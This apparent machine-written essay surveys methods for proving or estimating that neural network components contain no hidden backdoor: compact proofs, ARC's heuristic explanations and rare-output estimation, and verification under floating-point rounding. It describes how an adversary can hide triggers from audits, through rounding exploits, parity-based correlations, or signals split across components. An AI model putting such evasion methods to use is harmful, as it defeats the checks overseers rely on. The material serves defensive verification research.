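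Some hard tasks become manageable when one number, k, is small. The running time may grow steeply with k, but it grows only polynomially with everything else. This is called fixed-parameter tractability, and Barceló, Monet and colleagues explain it in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). For a given input, checking every way to remove neurons from a small group is tractable in this sense, because a group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, however large the network is. Finding a small sufficient circuit is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. Adolfi and colleagues show that it is at least as hard as finding k people in a social network who are all friends with one another, even when depth, weights and circuit size are all treated as parameters. They also rule out several kinds of approximate solution.

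### Which assumptions still hold

P ≠ NP was still unproved in early December 2026, though AI systems had settled several related problems during the year. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), then raised it when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

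ETH held that every algorithm for satisfiability with three-variable clauses needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that grows more slowly than that. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports the bound in OpenAI's version as a polynomial multiplied by

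2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

This is still far more than polynomial, so the implications of NP-completeness are unchanged. But ETH no longer supports the argument that checking components built from formulas must take fully exponential time.

OpenAI's algorithm makes no practical difference. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Even a proof that P = NP might come with an algorithm too slow to use, because such theorems describe only how running time grows.

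The fixed-parameter results lost more support when ETH was refuted. A fixed-parameter algorithm for finding k mutual friends would have refuted ETH, so ETH was a good reason to think that no such algorithm exists. That reason is gone, although the refutation does not supply an algorithm. The claim that small circuits stay hard to find in shallow networks therefore has less support than the NP-completeness results.

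### Hard cases and ordinary ones

NP-completeness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast checker fails on some networks, but the theorem does not establish which ones, or whether training ever produces them. The 40-bit key is an easy member of a hard family because its condition is a formula with 40 clauses of one variable each, such as "x₁" and "not x₂", and reading them gives the solution.

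Proofs of absence can be short too. Suppose a formula has a million clauses, two of which are "x₁" and "not x₁". Their neurons output ReLU(1 − x₁) and ReLU(x₁), which add up to 1 for every x₁ between 0 and 1. The remainder is then 0 whatever the other clauses contain. This argument is a certificate for the whole component, and anyone can check it without repeating the search that found it. Short certificates can't exist for every clean component unless NP = coNP, which most theorists also doubt, but a proof about one network only requires a certificate for that network.

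Experience with verifiers is mostly encouraging. Four of them solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, whose networks encode random formulas much as the example above does. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, solvers can still work well on the problems people care about. Adolfi and colleagues are less hopeful about circuits. They accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is mostly that existing search methods find inconsistent or unfaithful circuits, which could also be the fault of the methods.

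None of this reassures a defender whose opponent chooses the network. To hide a trigger, the opponent needs a hard problem and its solution, which is the trigger, and a worst-case theorem provides neither. Cryptography makes a stronger assumption, average-case hardness, which is that a fast procedure can generate random problems together with their solutions, and every efficient algorithm given only the problems fails on almost all of them. The standard example is multiplying two random primes. The person who chose the primes knows the factors of the product, but if the primes are large enough, no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a reasonable time.

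Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP implies that such procedures exist. The converse is true, because a fast algorithm for NP would also solve the problems that cryptography generates. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

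Average-case hardness lets an opponent produce a new hard case for every network, as with backdoors based on digital signatures. A defender can still refuse any component without a proof that it has no hidden function. A sound verifier never accepts a false proof, however well the trigger is hidden, but this policy also rejects clean components for which nobody can find a proof.

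## Shorter proofs and estimates from an understanding of the mechanism

Understanding how a component works can provide a proof that a general search would take too long to find. Suppose a component computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where x is a 64-bit whole number, and its role is to output x. Checking every input would take centuries, but the proof needs only two cases. If x is positive, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so the output is x. Otherwise, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is −x, so the output is 0 − (−x), which is also x.

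A correct account of a mechanism should therefore shorten the proof of what the mechanism does, and an account that doesn't is probably incomplete. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers, worked out how the models work, and wrote proofs that relied on that understanding to different degrees. Each proof gives a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. A good proof is short and gives a bound close to the true accuracy.

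Each proof contains a short general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The rest, which is nearly all of the proof's length, is the record of running that calculation on one model, so Gross and colleagues measured length in arithmetic operations.

### The Max-of-K transformer

The models read K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. Most of the work used K = 4, the longest sequence for which running every input was feasible. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no other neurons. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and on average they were right on 99.92% of sequences.

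The attention scores rise with the size of a number and hardly depend on which number comes last, so the head attends about 3.4 times as much to 41 as to 40. The output table then copies whatever number the head attends to. A direct path from the last number to the output contributes little. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

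Brute force runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16.8 million sequences, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion) and gives the exact accuracy. The first shortcut uses only the fact that the head consists of separate tables. Let m be the largest number in a sequence, q the last number and c any wrong answer. Write s(q, b) and v(b, c) for entries in the attention and output tables, as before, and u(q, c) for what the direct path adds to the score of c. Ignoring the small effects of position, the model prefers m to c exactly when

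Σⱼ exp(s(q, bⱼ)) · [ v(bⱼ, m) − v(bⱼ, c) + u(q, m) − u(q, c) ] > 0

Each number bⱼ in the sequence contributes one term, which doesn't depend on the other numbers once m, q and c are fixed. The sum for 50, 12, 30, 20 is therefore the average of the sums for 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20. If the model is right on both of those sequences, it must also be right on 50, 12, 30, 20.

The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers, which stand in for all the others. Assuming the worst order for each leaves at most 64³ × 4 cases, about a million. With the tables calculated in advance, this takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force. The guaranteed accuracy falls to 95.3%, because the proof doesn't count a sequence as correct if any of its stand-ins fails in the worst order.

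### What each shortcut costs

A proof that uses less computation than this can't consider every combination of three numbers, and must rely on the account of the mechanism. Since the head barely attends to numbers far below the maximum, the proof can group them and assume the worst case for the whole group. It can also use a single worst-case value for the direct path instead of recalculating the path's value for every pair of m and q. Gross and colleagues combined such steps into 100 strategies, bringing the total to 102 with the two longer proofs. They also validated the approach on 604 models with other values of K.

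The table gives averages over the 151 models. "Unexplained dimensions" is the number of facts about the model that a proof has to look up because the account doesn't supply them. A brute-force proof has to look up 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or 2³⁰ scores in total.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
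| Run sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Bound the tables separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without correcting for shared averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Treat attention as depending on size alone, and bound the error | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the error | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The correction for shared averages accounts for half the guarantee. Suppose one table contributes y and another contributes −y plus something small, where y is 0 or 10. The total is always close to 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives about −10. Moving the second table's average for each y into the first table cancels the large terms before the proof takes the minimums.

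More accurate accounts of the mechanism also gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. Of the 151 models, those whose attention came closest to depending on size alone tended to get the highest guarantees.

These theorems are about average accuracy, which is weaker than the absence of a hidden function. The 95.3% proof leaves about 790,000 sequences undecided, any of which could be a trigger, although a typical model is wrong on only about 13,000. In principle, one could check the undecided sequences by running the model on them, with about 5% of the compute brute force needs, but for longer sequences even 5% is far too many to run.

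### Structureless noise

The score table is a product of four matrices, and the largest part of each is simple. Gross and colleagues tried keeping only that part and bounding the rest. The true error in the table was small, but the bound on it was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. They call the leftover parts structureless noise because they found no pattern to explain why the errors don't build up.

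Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 terms, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are unrelated, the terms mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1, because it grows with the square root of the number of terms. If all the signs are the same, the total is 100. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for an error of 100, and in a deep network the next layer may multiply that error and add its own.

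The problem of the remainder also arises inside the component. A proof has to assume the worst combination of small contributions because a hidden function may be exactly that combination. In the component with the 40-bit key, changing one input bit changes the sum inside the extra neuron by only 1. On random inputs, this sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2, but on the key all 40 contributions add up in the same direction and the sum is 20 above its average. Treating the 40 small weights as noise that cancels would be correct on a trillion inputs but would miss the key.

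### Permutations and rectangles

Two follow-ups applied the method to networks with ordinary neurons, which the Max-of-K models lack. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024) trained 100 networks to combine two permutations of five objects, for example "swap the first two, then reverse the order". Five objects have 120 permutations, which gives 14,400 pairs. Earlier researchers had published two different accounts of how such networks work.

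The proof first builds an idealised network that follows the new explanation exactly. This network's margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the next best score. The task's symmetry makes the margin the same for every pair, so one run is enough to find it. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than that distance, the real network's answer must be right. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force.

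The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of these networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways, so the failed proofs had exposed a gap in it. One of the earlier explanations produced a bound of 0% for every network, yet intervention experiments like those used to support it gave similar results on a network that it could not describe correctly. A tight bound is therefore much stronger evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention, but a loose bound is weak evidence against one, because the person who translated the explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

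The second follow-up returned to modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had described what enters and leaves the layer of neurons in such a network, but not how the neurons get from one to the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add a and b modulo 59, and found that the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

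The integral runs over a full circle of angles φ, and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron has its own angle and contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve.

This account gives an error bound in time proportional to the number of neurons, without running all 3,481 sums. For the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5% of that size. The calculation assumes that the curve is always as steep as it can be, and it ignores cancellation between the errors of neighbouring rectangles. Yip and colleagues could see this cancellation but had no quick way to calculate it.

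Part of the remainder in this network helps it answer correctly. The integral contributes almost nothing for certain pairs of a and b, yet the network still gets them right. Each neuron also responds weakly to a second frequency, usually double its main one. This weaker response supplies the missing contribution, so dismissing it as noise would give a wrong explanation of why the network works.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations obtained by any method, because more accurate and simpler explanations yield better proofs. The demonstrations so far involve one-layer networks on mathematical tasks.

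### Assuming that errors are unrelated

ARC funded the Max-of-K work and concluded from it that proofs will not scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because a proof must account for every way parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Mathematicians often cannot prove that things are unrelated. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits of π, though almost everyone believes it.

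ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, in which we assume that terms are unrelated until someone points out a relation, and then revise the estimate. For the 10,000 unexplained terms above, this would give a total of around 1 instead of 100. ARC gives the example of a neuron that detects curves by reading from an earlier curve detector. A proof that the later neuron works would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal, whereas a heuristic explanation leaves out that possibility unless someone finds such a neuron.

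ARC also published a heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K model. It roughly follows the proof based on three distinct numbers, but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

Without the discipline of proof, one needs another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures in bits how surprising a behaviour remains once the explanation is known, and adds the surprise of the explanation itself:

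total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight bits as input and always outputs TRUE. Its two halves feed a final OR gate.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is OR, which gives TRUE on ¾ of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
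| Also, NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, surprise accounting treats the output for each of the 256 inputs as a coin flip that happened to come up TRUE. The last explanation shows that one half is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. This proves that no input triggers FALSE. The two earlier explanations are not proofs, but they still get credit for what they explain.

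The method also suggests when to stop looking for more structure. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it, so no better explanation should exist. More generally, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect further structure.

### Outputs too rare to sample

A heuristic estimate could be most useful for behaviour that almost never appears in testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares two ways to estimate how often a model outputs a particular token on inputs from a known distribution, when that output is too rare to appear in the available samples.

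Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution q that makes the target output more likely than it is under the original distribution p. To correct for the change, it weights each input x by p(x)/q(x), so an input that is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is correct on average, but the method still has to find inputs that produce the output.

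Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability that a network outputs a rare target token without finding an input that produces it. One version records the network's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into a part that pushes towards the target token and a part that doesn't. It then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, so 10,000 inputs provide 100 million combinations. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that such white-box methods beat plain sampling.

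The mixing step assumes that the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, points out that the method ensures only that the parts are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x². When activations have this kind of dependence, the estimate can be biased.

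### Competing with sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes a standard for such methods, the matching sampling principle. It holds that for every network architecture M there is an estimator G that does at least as well as random sampling, if someone gives it a suitable explanation π of the network. The explanation may be about as large as the network. For any ε, the estimator may use as much time as running the network 1/ε² times, and its error must satisfy

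E_c[ (G − E_x[M(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x(M(c, x)) ]

Here E is an average and Var is a variance. The right-hand side is the error expected from 1/ε² random samples. The input has two parts, x and a random context c, so that the explanation has to help with many questions at once. Without the context, the explanation could just contain the answer.

G must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this term, but the idea is never to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose we have reason to expect an average output of 0, but we test 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and get 1 every time. Random sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ until we found something in the network's structure that connected those inputs to the rest. Under this rule, clean tests by themselves can't rule out a hidden function, because it could be active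 on the untested inputs.

In 2025, ARC found estimators that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. Estimating this share is easier than deciding whether the formula can be satisfied at all. For example, an estimate of one assignment in 2⁴⁰ leaves open whether any assignment satisfies the formula.

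In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published the first result for neural networks, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimate the average output of multilayer perceptrons with random weights and Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs, without running the network. Their method starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates from the weights how each layer changes them. It can also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. They prove that, for a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, if the target error is small enough, a version of the method reaches it about n times faster than sampling.

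In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of the method in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. The advantage was larger for rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of about 2 in a million to within 30%, whereas sampling with the same computation would usually produce no such event.

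These results do not yet extend to trained networks, and with eight hidden layers the method did worse than sampling at the highest order tested. ARC has opened a contest to improve on it, with prizes of at least $100,000, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Training is a harder obstacle than depth. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method tracks the simplest departures from a bell curve, while training can make specific complicated ones important. The estimator would need information about which ones to track, which ARC hopes to produce step by step during training.

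### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's programme relies on the belief that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers stated this idea informally for mathematics, saying that an apparently outrageous coincidence happens for a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are circuits of logic gates that never map two different inputs to the same output.

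Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which reads a circuit C and a string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V(C, π) = 1
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

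P is the claim that a circuit has no trigger, where a trigger is an input ending in n zeros (the domain) whose output also ends in n zeros (the forbidden behaviour). For n = 10, the domain has about a million inputs. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving a forbidden output, so there would be about 1,000 triggers on average, and the probability of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴. A circuit without triggers is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance, and the conjecture is that the reason it has none can always be given in a short string.

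Such a string is weaker than a proof. If V had to reject all circuits that lack property P, rather than just 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC illustrates the difference with circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest without any pattern. About 37% of them have no trigger, by chance. V has to accept all of these, and because nothing visible distinguishes them from the 63% that do have a trigger, it will accept those too.

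The conjecture remains open. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* derives much stronger versions from a weak one, given an additional assumption. ARC says it might change its research direction if the conjecture is refuted.

### How a planted remainder defeats an estimate

An estimate of this kind belongs to the average-case grade, without the certainty of a proof. For the 40-bit component with random inputs, treating the bits as independent gives the exact trigger probability, 2⁻⁴⁰. A cruder estimate replaces the sum inside the extra neuron with a bell curve of the same average and spread. This gives an average remainder of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is about 500 times too high but still closer than the estimate of 0 from a million clean tests. Neither estimate bounds the remainder when the input is the key.

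Someone who plants a hidden function can also make the estimate itself wrong, by hiding a relation among terms that the estimator treats as independent. ARC illustrates the method's power with a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which is too low to measure by sampling. But if someone has arranged for them to occur together, the probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

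Checking for correlations might not reveal the arrangement. Suppose a layer computes 100 different combinations of 30 random input bits, each of which is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some subset are 1. Any two of these combinations are independent, so every correlation between them is zero. An estimator that used only these correlations would give a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ that all 100 equal 0. But they all equal 0 whenever the 30 input bits do, which happens about once in a billion inputs. A hidden function triggered by this event would run rarely enough to escape a million tests, and the estimate would wrongly imply that it practically never runs.

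Pointing out how the layer computes the 100 combinations would correct the estimate, so the defence depends on finding that structure. ARC accepts that this may be impossible from the finished weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if someone obfuscated a model's weights with suitable cryptography. ARC proposes watching training and recording structure as it forms. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues likewise expect that analysing networks chosen by an adversary will require access to the process that selected them.

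A laboratory that trains its own model can observe the training, but someone who receives a finished component can't. The supplier could provide an explanation with the weights, but ARC's version of the principle doesn't require that the estimator can verify it. The guarantee holds if an honest program wrote the explanation while observing the training, whereas a dishonest supplier would leave the hidden function's trigger out of the explanation.

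### Proofs written by AI

A proof doesn't have this weakness, because anyone can check it without trusting its author. But proofs have been laborious to find. Gross and colleagues devised their strategies by hand, for a model with one attention head. AI systems can now do this kind of work on a far larger scale. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

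The result bears on ARC's case against proof because the Riemann hypothesis is a statement about a lack of structure. Numbers with an even number of prime factors and numbers with an odd number seem to follow each other like coin flips. If they do, the counts of the two kinds below N should differ by roughly √N. The hypothesis is equivalent to a precise version of that claim. ARC's overview had used this sequence as an example of an unproven heuristic assumption. A lack of structure can therefore be provable, even when mathematicians have failed to prove it for 167 years.

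If proofs took less effort to produce, an AI system could write a separate argument for each component and look for the cancellations that Yip and colleagues saw but could not bound. People would still have to check that the theorem concerns the right weights, role, domain and tolerance, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would not rule out a hidden function.

Finding shorter proofs helps much more than writing longer ones. Seventeen million lines is about one line for each sequence in the Max-of-4 task, but there are 1.1 billion sequences of five numbers and 10¹⁸ of ten. The first proof found may also be much longer than necessary. A 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared five days after the original, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

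But no AI system, however capable, can find a short proof that doesn't exist. Unless NP = coNP, some clean components have no short proof that they are clean, and nobody knows how often training produces them. If an AI system searches for a year and finds neither a proof nor a trigger, the component may be clean but have no short proof of it, or it may have a trigger that only the person who planted it can find.

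## What a component proof leaves out: real arithmetic and other components

Even a valid proof about a component usually assumes exact real numbers and leaves out the components around it. The network that people run rounds its numbers and combines the outputs of thousands of components. The proof can therefore fail to rule out a hidden function that depends on rounding or on how the components interact.

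### One sum with two answers

A floating-point format stores each number with a fixed number of significant binary digits. The 64-bit format has 53, so just above 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) it can represent only even numbers. The number 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the standard rule rounds it to 2⁵³. The sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ therefore depends on the order of the additions:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ = 0

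(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, although the exact answer is 1. A neuron may add thousands of terms, and the software and hardware determine the order. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five implementations of the same type of layer on ordinary processors and graphics cards, and found that they usually made different rounding errors.

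A verifier can be sound in two senses. Theoretical soundness means that its bounds always contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier itself rounds numbers. Practical soundness means that its bounds always contain the output of the network as it actually runs.

Interval arithmetic can bound the exact result without bounding the network's computed output. A careful verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its own rounding can't exclude the exact result. If it adds the three numbers in the second order, it gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct. But a network that adds them in the first order outputs 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier had used the network's order, it would have got [0, 2], which contains both 0 and 1. To be safe without knowing the order, it would have to allow for every possible one,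 and there are 3.6 million ways to add ten terms one after another.

### Proofs that rounding has broken

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on classifiers of digits and photographs. They adjusted the brightness of images until the verifier could barely prove that no small change would alter the classification. For each implementation, they then found small changes that did alter it.

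Those failures needed an image at the edge of what the verifier could prove. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed that a network's designer can make the gap between verified and actual behaviour much larger. They added a backdoor to a digit classifier, and MIPVerify missed it completely. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

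The environment in which a network runs, such as the order or precision of its operations, can also trigger a backdoor. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, cites work on such backdoors by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), who found that every verifier they tested missed at least one backdoored network. Checking every input might not reveal the backdoor, because the network could behave correctly on the auditor's computer and misbehave on the customer's.

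Rounding seems to matter much less for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray examined a program that certifies image classifiers using exact arithmetic and has been formally proved correct. A search on three ordinary classifiers found no test image whose certificate was made false by rounding at the usual size of change. Murray found false certificates for other images, but only for changes smaller than about two millionths.

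The result was different when Murray chose the weights to exploit rounding. One digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% for the original. The program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a classifier of colour photographs, at least 370 certificates were false, 7.9% of those issued. The exact-arithmetic program couldn't detect the difference because the exact calculation had barely changed.

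### Ways to include the rounding

One remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as an integer with an agreed scale, so that 3.14 might become 314. Integer addition gives the same answer in every order, as long as the totals fit in the available range. The order can matter again if a program replaces a total that is too large with the largest allowed value. With a maximum of 127, for example, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100. The network still rounds when it converts its weights and rescales its results, but that rounding can be the same on every machine.

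Another option is to fix the order and precision of every operation. This helps only if the verifier models the same order. It also ties the proof to one way of running the network and may rule out faster ways of doing the same calculation.

Instead of fixing the order, a proof can use an error bound that holds for all of them. The rounding error of a sum is at most roughly the number of additions, times the format's relative rounding error, times the sum of the terms' sizes. For 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³, this gives

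2 × 2⁻⁵³ × 2⁵⁴ = 4

The actual error is at most 1, so the bound is valid but loose. Suppose D is such a bound for a component, and a proof in real arithmetic limits its remainder to δ. Then the remainder when the component runs is at most δ + D. The proof must also cover the rounded inputs the component receives, which may lie slightly outside the reachable set calculated with exact numbers.

Murray built a certifier on bounds of this kind. Let m be the margin, the gap between the scores of the network's answer and a competing class. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the margin, which limits how much it can change per unit of change in the input. In real arithmetic, no change of size ε or less can make the competing class win if m > Lε. Murray's condition for the network as it runs is

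m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every other input in the region.

The new certifier rejected all the false certificates that Murray found. On five of six models, the share of test inputs it certified was 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points lower than in real arithmetic. On the photograph classifier, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, though comparing the network with a more precise run of itself raised it to 33.0%. Certifying each input took a few milliseconds on a laptop. The certifier could prove nothing for networks running in a 16-bit format, which is a serious limitation because AI accelerators often use 16-bit or shorter formats. Its theory also assumes standard rounding after each operation, so it doesn't yet cover hardware that combines several operations before rounding.

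The most direct remedy is to verify the program that will run. Software verifiers do this by analysing the code, including its floating-point operations. They can catch rounding errors like those in the function x/(|x| + 1), which always rises with x in real arithmetic. In the 32-bit format, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and reports tests of eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, the average verifier got 11% right and 3% wrong, and reached no verdict on the rest.

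For now, code verification is more realistic for a single component than for the network around it. The verifiers solved an average of 42% of the problems about individual layers but only 3% of those about networks trained for control tasks. The tools have not improved steadily, either. The 2024 version of ESBMC, one of the better tools, solved 162 problems. The 2025 version solved 231 but gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version solved only 114, with no wrong answers.

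### A hundred small remainders

Proving that each component has no hidden function doesn't automatically prove the same for the whole network, even with perfect arithmetic. In a transformer, attention heads and layers of neurons add their outputs to a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, which later layers read. If 100 components each have a remainder of at most δ = 0.01, their remainders can add up to 1, the size of the remainder in the component with the 40-bit key. Someone could therefore divide that hidden function equally among 100 components, and each would pass its own check.

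The remainders may not cancel, so a guarantee has to divide the total tolerance among the components. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its neuron layers, so dividing a total tolerance of 0.01 equally gives each neuron about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. In the 16-bit format that Murray tested, rounding one number slightly above 1 can cause an error of almost 0.0005, about 1,800 times each neuron's share.

Average-case guarantees stop being useful even sooner. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) distinguish checking each step of an explanation separately from checking all the steps up to a given point together. If each step matches the network on 99% of inputs, two steps in a row are guaranteed to match on only 98%, because they may fail on different inputs. After 100 steps, the guarantee is 0%. They therefore recommend testing the combined steps directly. They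 point out that Nanda and colleagues tested individual parts of their explanation of modular addition, but not how errors accumulate across those parts.

### Noise that a later component can read

Small remainders can also carry a signal without adding up to anything large. Suppose components A and B both have the role "output 0", with a tolerance of 0.01. Each actually outputs either 0.01 or −0.01, and the sign looks random. The two signs are always opposite on ordinary inputs and always the same on a trigger. A later component C adds the two outputs, takes the absolute value and multiplies it by 50, which gives 0 on ordinary inputs and 1 on the trigger.

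| Input | Output of A | Output of B | Sum | Output of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Trigger | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 1 |

Someone who studies only A sees the same two values equally often, with or without a trigger, and the same is true of B. Comparing A's outputs with B's would reveal that they always cancel on ordinary inputs, but a proof about one component doesn't include that comparison.

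This network passes the audit because of a mistake in the proof about C. Suppose C's role is also "output 0". If the auditor assumes that A and B follow their roles exactly, C only receives two zeros, and its remainder on that input is 0. All three proofs are then correct, yet the network outputs 1 on a trigger. If the proof about C instead covers every pair of inputs between −0.01 and 0.01, it fails for any tolerance below 1, as it should. Like any check that covers inputs outside the reachable set, this one can also raise a false alarm.

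### Certificates that can be combined

The conditions for combining proofs follow from a short calculation. Consider a chain of components, where component i computes fᵢ and has the role gᵢ. Run the same input through the chain of components and through the chain of roles, and let eᵢ be the difference between the two results after step i. At each step, the component adds a new remainder of at most δᵢ. The role also passes on the difference from the previous step, multiplied by at most λᵢ. Therefore

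eᵢ ≤ δᵢ + λᵢ · eᵢ₋₁

For three components, this gives

e₃ ≤ δ₃ + λ₃δ₂ + λ₃λ₂δ₁

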